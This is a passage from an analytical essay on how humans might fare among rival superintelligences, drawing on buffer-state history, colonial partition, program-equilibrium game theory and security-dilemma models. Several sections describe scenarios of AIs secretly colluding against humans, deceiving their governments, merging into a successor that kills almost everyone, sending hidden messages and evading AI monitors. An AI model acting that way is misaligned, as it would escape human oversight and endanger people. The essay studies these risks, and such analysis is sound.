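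Having more AIs makes errors easier to catch if the AIs examine a plan before anyone carries it out, but it adds risk if each can act alone. If ten AIs each have an independent, even chance of noticing a flaw in a plan, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. This benefit is weaker if the AIs learned from the same data, because they may overlook the same flaw. The added risk matters most for errors that cannot be undone. If each AI has a 1 per cent chance per year of making a mistake that kills everyone, the yearly risk is 1 per cent with one AI and nearly 10 per cent with ten.

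*Humble Superintelligence* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes how the danger arises even among agents who all mean well. If an action needs only one participant, a single dissenter can bring it about even when 99 per cent of the others think it a bad idea. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, proposes designing superintelligences to be cautious and "multilateral". They would try a small step, wait to see what happened, and seek the approval of humans and of AIs built along different lines before going further. Such AIs could use each other's corrections, but a group with even one AI unwilling to wait would still be exposed to that AI's mistakes.

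## How have weak peoples and states fared among stronger rivals?

Many states and peoples have lived among rivals who were each strong enough to destroy them. None of those rivals was a superintelligence, and either side of the argument can easily find a case that suits it. A few scholars have studied large numbers of cases.

### States that disappeared

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal studies "state death", which happens when a state formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently.

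*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) used event history analysis, a statistical method for studying how long things survive. It found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, controlling for power and alliances. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and become stronger and better positioned, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. A state's own power was only weakly related to its survival.

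Student notes on Fazal's article, Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, put a buffer state's risk of violent death in any year at about 2.4 times that of a comparable state elsewhere. The exact figure is second-hand, but Fazal also reports a higher risk for buffers in her own summary. According to the notes, she reasons that a state with only one powerful neighbour is safer because nobody is racing that neighbour to seize it.

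This counts against the idea that rivalry protects the weak. If humans lived between A and B as Poland lived between Russia and Prussia, the rivalry itself would endanger them. Fazal's sample also leaves out many of the weakest parties because, according to the notes, it includes only states with at least 500,000 people and international recognition. Most of the peoples that empires absorbed had neither, and humans among superintelligences would probably resemble those peoples more than they would resemble Belgium.

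### Balances that did not last

Any protection that depends on a balance of power also ends when the balance does. Most of what scholars believe about such balances comes from modern Europe, where several great powers coexisted for centuries. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests the theory that a balance of power is the normal condition among states. It uses eight case studies of premodern or non-European systems, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states, ancient India, and China before its unification.

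In the cases studied by Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, the outcome was hegemony "over and over again", meaning that one state came to control the foreign policy of most of the others. Their project also produced a journal article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007). The team did not choose its eight cases at random, so they cannot show how often balances fail in general, but they are strong evidence against the claim that balances always form.

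Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why balancing fails. States far from the danger leave others to resist it, and some join the rising power for a share of the gains. States may not learn until late which of their rivals is the real threat. The rising power can also buy off its opponents one at a time. Rivals could in principle copy whatever made it strong, but powerful groups at home often block the necessary reforms.

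AIs might avoid some of these problems, since an AI could perhaps copy a rival's methods in days. But the same book predicts that empires will grow larger when rulers find better ways to govern distant territory. An AI that could send a copy of itself to run each new factory would find this much easier than Rome did. New powers such as Russia and the United States also helped Europe by entering the system and opposing whoever was rising at its centre. AIs that already covered the Earth could not count on such newcomers.

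### Poland, Siam and the Haudenosaunee

In the eighteenth century, Poland lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. For decades it survived partly because none of them wanted another to have it. In 1772, with Austria alarmed by Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire, all three took Polish land at once so that none fell behind. Historians call this "compensation", and Kaufman and colleagues note that it lets great powers keep their relative positions as they expand.

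The Poles then did much of what a threatened state is supposed to do. They allied with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a stronger constitution in 1791. When Russia invaded the following year, Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in taking more of the country. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left in 1795, and Poland did not become independent again until 1918.

Siam, now Thailand, had British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims east of the Mekong. Three years later Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into the central river basin, the country's economic heart, without the other's consent. Siam was not a party to the agreement. It gave France more land in 1904 and 1907, and gave Britain its rights over four Malay states in 1909,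 but it never became a colony.

The core of Siam survived mainly because Britain and France wanted to avoid a common border there more than either wanted the land. Britain also already dominated Siam's foreign trade and had little to gain from governing the country. Siam's kings helped by modernising the administration and giving up outlying territory when they had to. Fazal argues in her later book, *State Death*, that buffer states tend to die unless something limits their neighbours' resources or incentives. Siam fits that exception, though its protection covered only the part of the country that both rivals wanted to keep between them.

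The Haudenosaunee, whom Europeans called the Iroquois, were a confederacy of five and later six nations in what is now New York State. In 1701 they made peace with France and its Native allies at Montreal, and promised to stay neutral in wars between France and England. Neutrality worked for about half a century. Both empires courted the confederacy with gifts and trade, because either would suffer if it joined the other. This is the best historical support for the argument that rival superintelligences might find humans worth having as allies.

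The Iroquois could no longer play France and Britain against each other once France lost. In the peace treaty of 1763, France gave up Canada and its other claims east of the Mississippi without consulting the peoples who lived there. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, considered gifts and gunpowder for Native peoples to be bribes and had already cut them back. Many Seneca, one of the six Iroquois nations, joined an uprising in 1763 that hastened a British ban on settlement west of the Appalachians. But settlers ignored the ban, and a treaty in 1768 moved the boundary west.

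A second rivalry, between Britain and its American colonies, soon followed but did not restore the old protection. The war split the confederacy. American troops burned about forty Haudenosaunee towns in 1779, and Britain made peace with the United States in 1783 without mentioning its Native allies in the treaty. Neutrality had been valuable while both empires were content with it and neither could easily reach Haudenosaunee country, but by 1779 an army could march in.

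### The colonial powers

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, makes a broader argument from colonial history in a comment on Wei Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), a post about whether AIs could cooperate more easily than people do. He writes that the European powers constantly fought one another, yet divided up other continents more or less peacefully. He imagines a Native American who expects to benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among Europeans, and who plans to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power. That plan would have been a disaster, and Kokotajlo expects humans who rely on competition among AIs to do no better.

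Some Indian rulers came close to trying the plan. As Fazal recounts, Britain signed treaties with states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, and many Indian leaders took this as recognition that theirs were states like any other. But Britain did not treat them as equals. It never set up diplomatic missions there, and it often went on to conquer them. More generally, African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with the imperial powers were more likely to lose their independence than countries in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted those powers' consulates and embassies.

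Kokotajlo's picture fits the nineteenth century much better than the eighteenth, when Europeans often fought over colonies. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) finds that between 1815 and 1914 no European state conquered territory from another's formally established colonies. One dataset used in the paper lists 18 wars within Europe in that century and none between European empires over colonies. Meanwhile, the same states were conquering much of Africa and Asia.

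Timing may explain why the Haudenosaunee had bargaining power that most African states later lacked. Britain and France were willing to fight each other for North America and wanted local help. Once European states had agreed on how to recognise each other's claims, they had less need for local allies against one another.

In 1898 a small French expedition reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, before the British, and the two countries came close to war. The rival commanders there were scrupulously polite to each other, and the British one proposed a whisky and soda. Each country argued at length that it had respected the other's rights. Britain used its recent conquest of the Sudanese state that had ruled the area as one of its legal arguments against the French. The French expedition eventually withdrew.

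Goettlich attributes this restraint to law and to a shared belief that Europeans were "civilised" and most other people were not. Other explanations are possible, since no European states with active colonial rivalries fought each other for any reason during the period. The restraint did not cover outsiders. Even the Ottoman Empire, which had a recognised place in the European balance of power, could not rely on it. The great powers committed themselves to its territorial integrity in 1856, then repeatedly took its possessions by force. In 1878 they settled the aftermath of a Russian invasion of the empire largely without it.

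Rival colonisers also had a common interest in keeping control of the people they ruled. When war began in 1914, some settlers and officials in British and German East Africa wanted to stay neutral, partly because they feared that fighting would encourage uprisings against both powers. The British government overruled them. The winners later divided Germany's colonies among themselves, so even an all-out war between the rivals did not free the people they ruled.

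### A share that became valuable

The Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, are an example of what can happen to a weaker people's promised share when no rival of the stronger state backs the promise. The Lakota and their allies had fought the United States well enough to make it abandon a line of forts, and in 1868 the two sides signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie. The treaty reserved a large territory, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux nations, of which the Lakota are one, and made any later sale of the land invalid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed.

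In 1874 an army expedition reported gold in the Black Hills. Miners rushed in, and the government tried to buy the hills from the Sioux. When that failed, it stopped keeping the miners out. War followed in 1876, and Congress threatened to cut off the food rations on which many Sioux depended unless they gave up the land. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed the agreement to do so, but Congress took the hills in 1877.

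In 1980, the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $17 million plus interest for the taking. The Sioux have refused the money and still ask for the land. The treaty had some legal force, since the government owed compensation under its own law, but the Sioux did not get the hills back.

The promise had seemed to give up little in 1868, when the government knew little about what the land contained. Aeon's *How it became wrong for nations to conquer others* attributes American expansion mainly to settlers, though the government enabled and encouraged them. An AI might control its subordinates better than Washington controlled miners. But it would still be tempted to take back land it had promised to humans if that land turned out to be an excellent site for a power plant, just as gold had tempted the United States.

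### How far the analogy goes

In some respects, these cases are too optimistic a guide to how humans would fare among rival superintelligences. Haudenosaunee warriors and British soldiers differed little in fighting ability, which is why both Britain and France wanted Haudenosaunee help. The weaker party could also sometimes catch up. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia. Humans could not expect to catch up with superintelligences in fifty years, or perhaps ever.

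About half of the states that have lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did. Poland regained its independence because Poles were still living there when the three empires that had divided it collapsed. An AI that needed the land for industry might leave no people there to restore a state.

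Other differences favour humans. Humans are building the AIs and will try to give them values that favour people, whereas the Haudenosaunee neither built the British Empire nor had any say in what its officials wanted. This seems to me the most important way the colonial analogy could fail, but mild goodwill would not be enough. Goettlich gives the example of Alexis de Tocqueville, who condemned the brutality of other countries' colonial regimes but supported France's conquest of Algeria. A would treat humans better than that, because it wants them to keep a share. B might too, depending on how well its training worked.

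Violent state death almost stopped after 1945, although most of the world's states could not have defended themselves against a great power. Fazal attributes much of this to a norm against conquest, which governments followed largely out of self-interest because disputes over territory had caused so many wars. States sometimes enforced the norm by force, as when a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait after Iraq tried to annex it in 1990. Weak states also became useful to rival powers again, as the United States and the Soviet Union competed for the support of newly independent countries.

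The norm against conquest may not last even among humans. *Conquests Are Back* (Fazal, 2025) describes it as crumbling after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It is also unclear how much of the improvement for weak states was due to the norm. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz, 2025) distinguishes political explanations, such as the norm, from economic and technological ones. Modern countries can grow rich through industry, services and trade without taking their neighbours' land, so conquest is less tempting than it was. If that was the main reason, it gives humans little reassurance about AI, because an AI building factories and power plants as fast as it could would have a use for land.

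## Would rival AIs make deals that leave humans out?

Britain and France settled their quarrel over Fashoda without fighting, and the people of the upper Nile had no part in the settlement. Two rival superintelligences, A and B, would have at least as much reason to settle. Suppose A has 60 per cent of the world's strength and B has 40 per cent, each one's chance of winning a war equals its share, and a war would destroy a quarter of everything they want. If everything they want is worth 100, fighting is worth 45 to A on average (60 per cent of the remaining 75) and 30 to B. Both would prefer a division in proportion to strength, 60 to 40, to a war, and the same is true of any division that gives A between 45 and 70.

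Human states are often in the same position and fight anyway, sometimes because neither side trusts the other to keep to a settlement. AIs might have better ways to make their promises binding. That would help A and B keep the peace, but they might find it easiest to divide the humans' share between them.

### Promises that a rival can check

Game theorists study this kind of mistrust with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they play only once, standard theory predicts that both will defect.

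That prediction can fail if the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) points out that this is safe but brittle, since two CliqueBots that differed by a single character would defect against each other. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove mathematically that its opponent will cooperate with it.

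Two FairBots will cooperate even though each waits for a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it is provable, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so the FairBots cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats this as a proof of concept for AI agents that do business with one another, because programs can be transparent to each other in a way that humans cannot.

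A real AI may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about it. Another program avoids this problem by simulating its opponent instead of reasoning about it. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates what the opponent would do against it, and does the same. If the opponent is a program of the same kind, the simulation will contain another simulation, and so on. After about 20 levels on average, one of them cooperates without simulating further, and the rest copy it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this works even with programs that are hard to interpret. However, it does not extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number grows exponentially.

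These programs make a single choice, and each has its opponent's true code. But A could show B one program while running another on a hidden machine, or change its code later, so reading each other's code would not be enough for A and B to disarm safely.

### Merging two AIs into one

A merger might solve that problem. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs to two companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to keep negotiating and enforcing contracts, while companies that merge instead have to stop managers from serving themselves at the company's expense. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would need to check the new AI only once, while they were building it. Dai thinks this is much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

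For A and B, the merger could go like this:

1. They bargain over the weights. Given their strengths, they might agree that the successor should maximise 0.6 × (A's goals) + 0.4 × (B's goals).
2. They design the successor together and build it at a site that both can watch.
3. They hand over their data centres, factories and weapons in stages.
4. A and B shut down, leaving the successor with no rival.

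Cheating is most likely during the handover. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, explains why it would be risky. A side that cheats after replacing 30 per cent of its machines has to fight those machines as well as its rival. At that point B would have a strength of 28 against 72, and A would have 42 against 58. But A remains stronger than everyone else combined until it has handed over a sixth of its machines, so B has most to fear at the beginning. A can afford to hand over first, because B's 40 is never enough to win. (This assumes that strength simply adds up and that the successor is faithful to the deal.)

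How much each AI gets depends on both the weights and how the AIs value extra resources. If their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what they have, so that each extra unit adds less than the last, the successor will spend 60 per cent on A's goals and 40 per cent on B's. If they value every unit equally, the successor gets its highest score by spending everything on A's goals. B would refuse that deal and insist on a fixed division.

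Humans have weight in this formula only if A or B cares about them. Suppose A gives a tenth of its weight to the human share. Humans then have a weight of 0.06 in the successor's goals and, with the logarithmic preferences, get 6 per cent of the resources. In a war they would get 7.5 per cent if A won and nothing if B won, or 4.5 per cent on average. The merger is therefore better for them than a war, although they would have had 10 per cent if B had never existed.

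Dai concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. He also describes a version for minds that cannot merge, in which each rewrites its own goals to match an agreed combination while a trusted third party checks the result. This process might stop short of a singleton, because when only two groups are left, nobody can act as the third party.

In his later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he expects AIs to cooperate more easily than humans do and on a larger scale. If humans could still switch off or modify A, it would be at a disadvantage, since B could not rely on a bargain that A's overseers might cancel. Human control over A would therefore protect people from an unwelcome merger, but would also make it harder for A to secure a peace that included humans.

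### Two imagined deals

In one of the two endings of AI 2027, the leading American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, both have goals their makers did not intend. In 2028 they secretly agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 then tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and DeepCent-2 makes the same argument about America in Beijing. To keep up, each government gives its AI more factories and a larger role in the military.

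In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race by replacing both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want America and China to flourish, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. The next year it kills almost everyone because people have become an obstacle to its expansion.

This story illustrates how humans could misread a rivalry. Both governments see an arms race and think their own AI is on their side, but the AIs have already made a deal. That deal requires the AIs to know how to give a superintelligence exactly the goals they agreed on, which nobody can do today. Because the story is fiction, it is not evidence that AIs would do any of these things.

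In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that such a deal would work. If Agent-5 were much more capable, DeepCent-2 could not tell whether it was cheating in the design. An AI's values may also be too entangled with the rest of it to extract and put in a successor. Gatlen's intuition is that there is about a 90 per cent chance Agent-5 would need more than a year to do this accurately.

The AIs might prefer a lottery to a war. Suppose a war would end with Agent-5 in control 40 per cent of the time, DeepCent-2 in control 10 per cent of the time, and both destroyed otherwise. If they agreed to delete one of themselves at random, with an 80 per cent chance that Agent-5 survived, each would double its chance of winning. But the loser would have to allow its own deletion, and there would be no stronger party to force it to.

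The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a deal that is much better for humans, mainly because one of the AIs, Elara-3, is on their side. Elara-3 works for the United States. Its opponents, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have access to drones and biological weapons but put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. They offer to leave the Earth to Elara-3 and divide the rest of the universe, with half going to Deep-2 and a quarter each to Agent-4 and Elara-3. The three AIs design another Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement.

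Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war against Elara-3, yet they get three-quarters of space. They can ask for so much because a war would kill a great many people, which matters to Elara-3 but not to them. Elara-3's concern for humans gets humans a share of space, but it also lets its rivals demand more by threatening war.

Elara-3 does not represent all humans either. It tells the White House about the bargain, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about a public arms-control treaty. China's government learns too late that the AIs have betrayed it, and later falls.

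Even in fiction, this peace is hard to enforce. Consensus-1 needs special chips that take almost a year to make. The treaty's members shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for the first few months, and they also have to search for hidden data centres. According to the commentary on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, attempts to write an ending without Consensus-1 ran into various problems, though this may only reflect a lack of imagination.

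### Can humans stop AIs from colluding?

The AIs in both scenarios find ways to communicate secretly. Humans who still controlled their AIs might be able to prevent this, or even turn the AIs against each other. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes, and then disputes, the reasoning behind such plans: AIs that do not share humanity's goals probably do not share each other's, so humans might be able to arrange things so that each AI does better by betraying the others.

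On the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect sufficiently capable AIs to make deals that leave humans out. They think AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be verifiably trustworthy, or build a successor together. They think humans could not take part because they could not design a trustworthy mind or tell an honest proposal from a deceptive one.

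They also think that the work humans most want done would give AIs the strongest motive to collude. Suppose people use several misaligned AIs to help build a superintelligence aligned with humans. If the project succeeds, the misaligned AIs will never have another chance to take the universe's resources for themselves, so they have the most reason to look for a deal just as the project nears completion. Adding an AI monitor creates another problem, because the monitor has to be clever enough to see through the others' tricks but not clever enough to betray humans itself. If Anyone Builds It adds that AIs can already send each other secret messages, even if trained separately.

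The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion depends on conditions that designers can control. The table paraphrases his list of these conditions.

| Condition | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many |
| If one AI refuses | The others can go ahead | The plan fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
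| Communication | Any AI can reach any other | Only a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to others | Made once and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared by all | Not shared |

Drexler mainly has in mind systems that answer questions inside an organisation that humans run. Some systems propose plans and others look for flaws. Humans choose among the plans, specialised AIs carry them out, and different AIs check the results. The organisation can give each system only the information its task requires and no memory of earlier tasks. The system would then have little chance to arrange a conspiracy and perhaps no stake in one.

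Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is weakest against this kind of system. AIs cannot show each other their code if they have no way to make contact, and an AI that sees one isolated question may not know there is anyone to collude with. A superintelligence also might not be able to read the mind of an equal that was trying to deceive it, since that might be much harder than reading a human mind.

Drexler's argument is weakest where the AIs are already free to act. A and B can talk, remember past dealings and watch each other. One honest critic may be enough to expose a deceptive answer, but a strong enough group of AIs could seize power even if others refused to help. Critics based on the same model might also all keep quiet for the same reason.

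Developers also have to want the restrictions. Drexler thinks they are practical and often useful in their own right, since diverse critics improve answers and limited channels reduce unwanted dependence between components. But companies can profit from AIs that remember, talk to each other and work for long periods without supervision. Even if most developers followed Drexler's advice, others could still build a few unrestricted AIs.

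### Conflict or exclusion

AIs that cannot make binding deals face a security dilemma, in which even a cooperative AI has reason to arm. If humans cannot prevent AIs from dealing with each other, making those deals more reliable reduces this danger but increases the risk that the AIs will agree to take the humans' share and divide it.

Humans could suffer from both a deal that leaves them out and an arms race between A and B. The two AIs would need little trust to divide the humans' land, because each could occupy the part nearest to it and see what the other had taken. They would need much more trust to reach a lasting agreement to disarm. They might therefore divide the land and still arm against each other, roughly as the European empires did before 1914. They might also learn how to merge only after a dangerous period of rivalry.

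Humans can gain from an agreement if at least one party cares about them. A could insist that the successor's goals include the human share, which would no longer depend on A surviving a war with B. B might accept this readily if it mainly wanted to build in space and had no special use for the Earth. But A and B would have to specify the share correctly, because if the successor understood "a share for humans" differently from A, no rival would be left to correct it.

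Humans can also gain if they control something the AIs need. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs needed governments to sign the treaty and let Consensus-1 run on most of the world's AI chips. Those governments could have asked for a secure share in return. They agreed without one because they thought the treaty was much narrower than it was, could not check the AIs' promises, and saw few alternatives apart from war. Once Consensus-1 was running on the chips, their consent no longer gave them any leverage.

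This kind of bargaining power may not last even if humans use it well. A co-author of *AI Rights for Human Safety* concedes that humans and AIs might eventually run out of mutually beneficial trades. Humans who had relied on being useful would then need an agreement that the AIs could not revise, or an AI that still wanted them to have a share.

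## Why might AIs that want peace still arm against each other?

Suppose A and B are cooperative AIs that have not merged and cannot make binding promises, and that neither wants anything the other has. Each has to decide whether to arm, which here means doing anything that would help it win a war, from building drones to collecting undisclosed flaws in the other's software. The table gives A's payoffs in a simple version of this choice, and B's are symmetric.

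| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| A arms | 3 | 2 |

If two AIs, A and B, both want peace, each does best when neither arms. A does slightly worse if it arms and B doesn't, because it uses resources on weapons it doesn't want to use. If both arm, both waste resources and live with some risk of war. A does worst if it is unarmed and B is armed.

Let q be the probability that B restrains itself. A's expected payoff is 4q if it shows restraint and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, if it arms. Restraint is at least as good as arming when 4q ≥ 2 + q, or q ≥ 2/3. If A thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will arm, A should arm, even though it would prefer that neither did.

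Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) takes the second name from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who trap a stag together all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter ranks the four outcomes in the same order as A does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player's favourite outcome is to exploit the other. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein expect humans and AIs to be in a Prisoner's Dilemma by default.

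A and B have two stable outcomes, one in which both show restraint and one in which both arm. Doubt alone can lead them to arm. Suppose A is certain that B wants peace, but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B mistakes A for an aggressor and will therefore arm. A then sees a 60 per cent chance that B will show restraint, which is too low for A to risk restraint itself, so it arms. B sees this and concludes that it was right to worry. Talking about the problem may not help because, as Jervis points out, a hunter who voices suspicion of the others gives them a reason to suspect him.

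Planners can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum recommended building after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

### More rivals, and sturdier ones

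A needs to trust each rival more if it has more rivals. Suppose each one is 90 per cent likely to restrain itself, independently of the others, and a single armed rival is enough to give A the worst outcome. With three rivals, the chance that all of them restrain themselves is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent, so restraint is still worthwhile for A. Adding a fourth, equally peaceful rival lowers the chance to 66 per cent, just below the threshold for restraint, so A should arm.

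A working balance of power would change this. If any three of A's four rivals could and would protect it from the fourth, A could tolerate one of them arming. The chance that at least three don't arm is about 95 per cent. The number of AIs therefore matters less than whether the peaceful ones would protect each other.

The threshold also depends heavily on how bad it is to be exploited, which the table scores as zero. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive a surprise attack does not have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe enough on its island to wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait, and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs.

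If A kept working copies of itself in many places, being unarmed against an armed B might be worth 1.5 to it instead of 0. A would then need only a one-in-three chance that B restrained itself, and could tolerate ten rivals that were each 90 per cent likely to restrain themselves, instead of three. But B might see the copies as preparation for an attack, as it did A's hardened bunkers. Jervis thinks states are safest when each would lose little if others cheated but a great deal if cooperation broke down completely, because each can then risk trusting others and has little to gain from betraying them.

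Economic dependence could give an AI a reason to stay peaceful. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft posted on a forum, describes an AI that relies on people to maintain and expand its data centres. Mutual peace is worth 4,000 to the AI, attacking peaceful humans is worth 3,000, a war in which both sides attack is worth 500, and being attacked without fighting back is worth nothing. With these invented payoffs, the AI does better to stay peaceful if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that humans will. The draft predicts that an AI less dependent on people would do better to attack, whatever they did. Two AIs whose factories needed each other's parts might have a similar reason for restraint, as long as neither could make the parts itself.

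### Jervis's two conditions

According to Jervis, how much A's precautions threaten B depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether B can tell defensive steps from offensive ones.

The offence-defence balance depends partly on how many resources it takes to defend against a given amount of weaponry. Suppose A adds 100 units of weapons, and B can restore its safety with 50 units of defences. If B's defences worry A a little and each side keeps responding with half of what the other just added, A adds 25 units next, and the race dies out after the two have added about 200 units between them. If each response must instead be 1.5 times as large as the last step, B adds 150, A adds 225, and the race continues until one side runs out of resources or attacks.

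The other part is whether it is better to strike first with existing forces. In 1914 European governments believed that it was on land. Each army expected an insurmountable advantage if it moved before the other had mobilised, and each knew that the other thought so too. Nobody believed this about war at sea, because mines, submarines and coastal forts made it foolish to attack a fleet in port. The navies therefore prepared to defend themselves while the armies attacked. The generals were wrong about the land war, as trenches and machine guns soon showed, but their belief had already helped to start it.

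The second condition matters because a peaceful AI can arm itself without frightening anyone if others can see that its arms are defensive. Combining the two conditions gives four possibilities for A and B.

| | Defensive steps look different | They look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | Both can be safe, and an aggressor gives itself away | Both may arm, but a modest response restores safety |
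| Offence has the advantage | An aggressor gives some warning, but peaceful AIs may still want offensive weapons | Each has to prepare for the worst and may strike first |

It is hard to say whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. In computer security, an attacker may need only one flaw, whereas the defender has to find them all. But an AI that finds a flaw in its own software can repair every copy at once, and a superintelligence might write programs with very few flaws. Biological weapons would probably favour attackers if humans were the targets. These weapons would not directly harm an AI's hardware, but B could use them to threaten A by threatening the people A cares about.

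The belief that offence has the advantage may do harm even if it is false. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state worried about a first strike might be quick to shoot in a crisis, whether or not the worry was justified. They also note that secret cyberattacks could compromise one side's systems without its knowledge. A side that cannot rule this out may reasonably think its defences are weaker than they look and it has less time than it seems.

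AI does badly on the second condition. The skill that lets A find and repair flaws in its own software also lets it find flaws in B's. A large data centre would look the same from outside whether it was being used to design vaccines or viruses. Even an accurate count of A's chips would tell B little about how well A could use them in a war. Some steps are easier to interpret. For example, A could publish every flaw it found so that B could repair its own systems too, which would give up a possible weapon in a way B could check. Rendall and colleagues also expect that advanced AI could help to monitor arms-control agreements. Until it does, rival AIs seem to be closest to the bottom right of the table, mainly because B would struggle to tell what A was preparing for.

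### Why an arms race need not end in war

A and B might arm heavily and never fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that the security dilemma alone does not explain war, because it does not explain why the two sides fail to make a deal. War is destructive, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting.

Fearon treats war as a costly lottery. Let everything in dispute be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning it all, and let the war cost A and B the amounts c_A and c_B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If A and B care only about their average gain, both prefer a peaceful division to war whenever it gives A a share between

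**p − c_A and p + c_B.**

This range always exists if both costs are above zero. In the earlier example, A had 60 per cent of the world's strength and the costs were 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B, so the range ran from 0.45 to 0.70.

A rational explanation of war therefore has to account for why the two sides fail to settle within this range. Fearon finds two good reasons. Each side may have private information about its strength or determination and a reason to bluff about it, so they may never agree on what a fair settlement is. Or they may face a commitment problem, where both would prefer a certain settlement to war but one would later gain by breaking it. He also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, but thinks the parties could usually add payments, take turns or draw lots.

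A large first-strike advantage creates a commitment problem even between equals, and even if neither AI is greedy or mistaken about the other. Suppose A and B have 1 to divide, whichever attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each would lose 0.1 in a war. An AI that strikes first can then expect 0.6, so a settlement would have to give each of them at least 0.6 to remove the temptation, which is more than there is to divide. If a first strike won only 55 per cent of the time, each would need 0.45 and an equal division would satisfy both. With these losses from war, peace fails once a first strike is more than 60 per cent likely to win.

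### Attacking now because later will be worse

A commitment problem can also arise if one side is growing faster than the other. Suppose A is stronger than B today but expects B to overtake it. They are disputing something that yields 1 unit now and 1 unit later, and whoever wins a war now keeps both.

1. If A attacks now, it wins with probability 0.8 at a cost of 0.1. It can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.
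2. If A waits, B will later be able to win with probability 0.9, also at a cost of 0.1. A war would then be worth 0.8 to B, so B will not accept less than 0.8 of the later unit. A will get at most 0.2 of it.
3. Even if B gives A the whole of the first unit to keep the peace, A will get at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 by waiting.

A does better by attacking, although a deal exists that both would prefer. A war now is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. If B kept a promise to give A the first unit and 0.6 of the second, A would get 1.6 and B 0.4, and both would be better off than if they fought. But once B is strong, it can get 0.8 of the second unit by threatening war, so it would have no reason to accept 0.4. So even if B makes the promise sincerely now, A would be unwise to rely on it.

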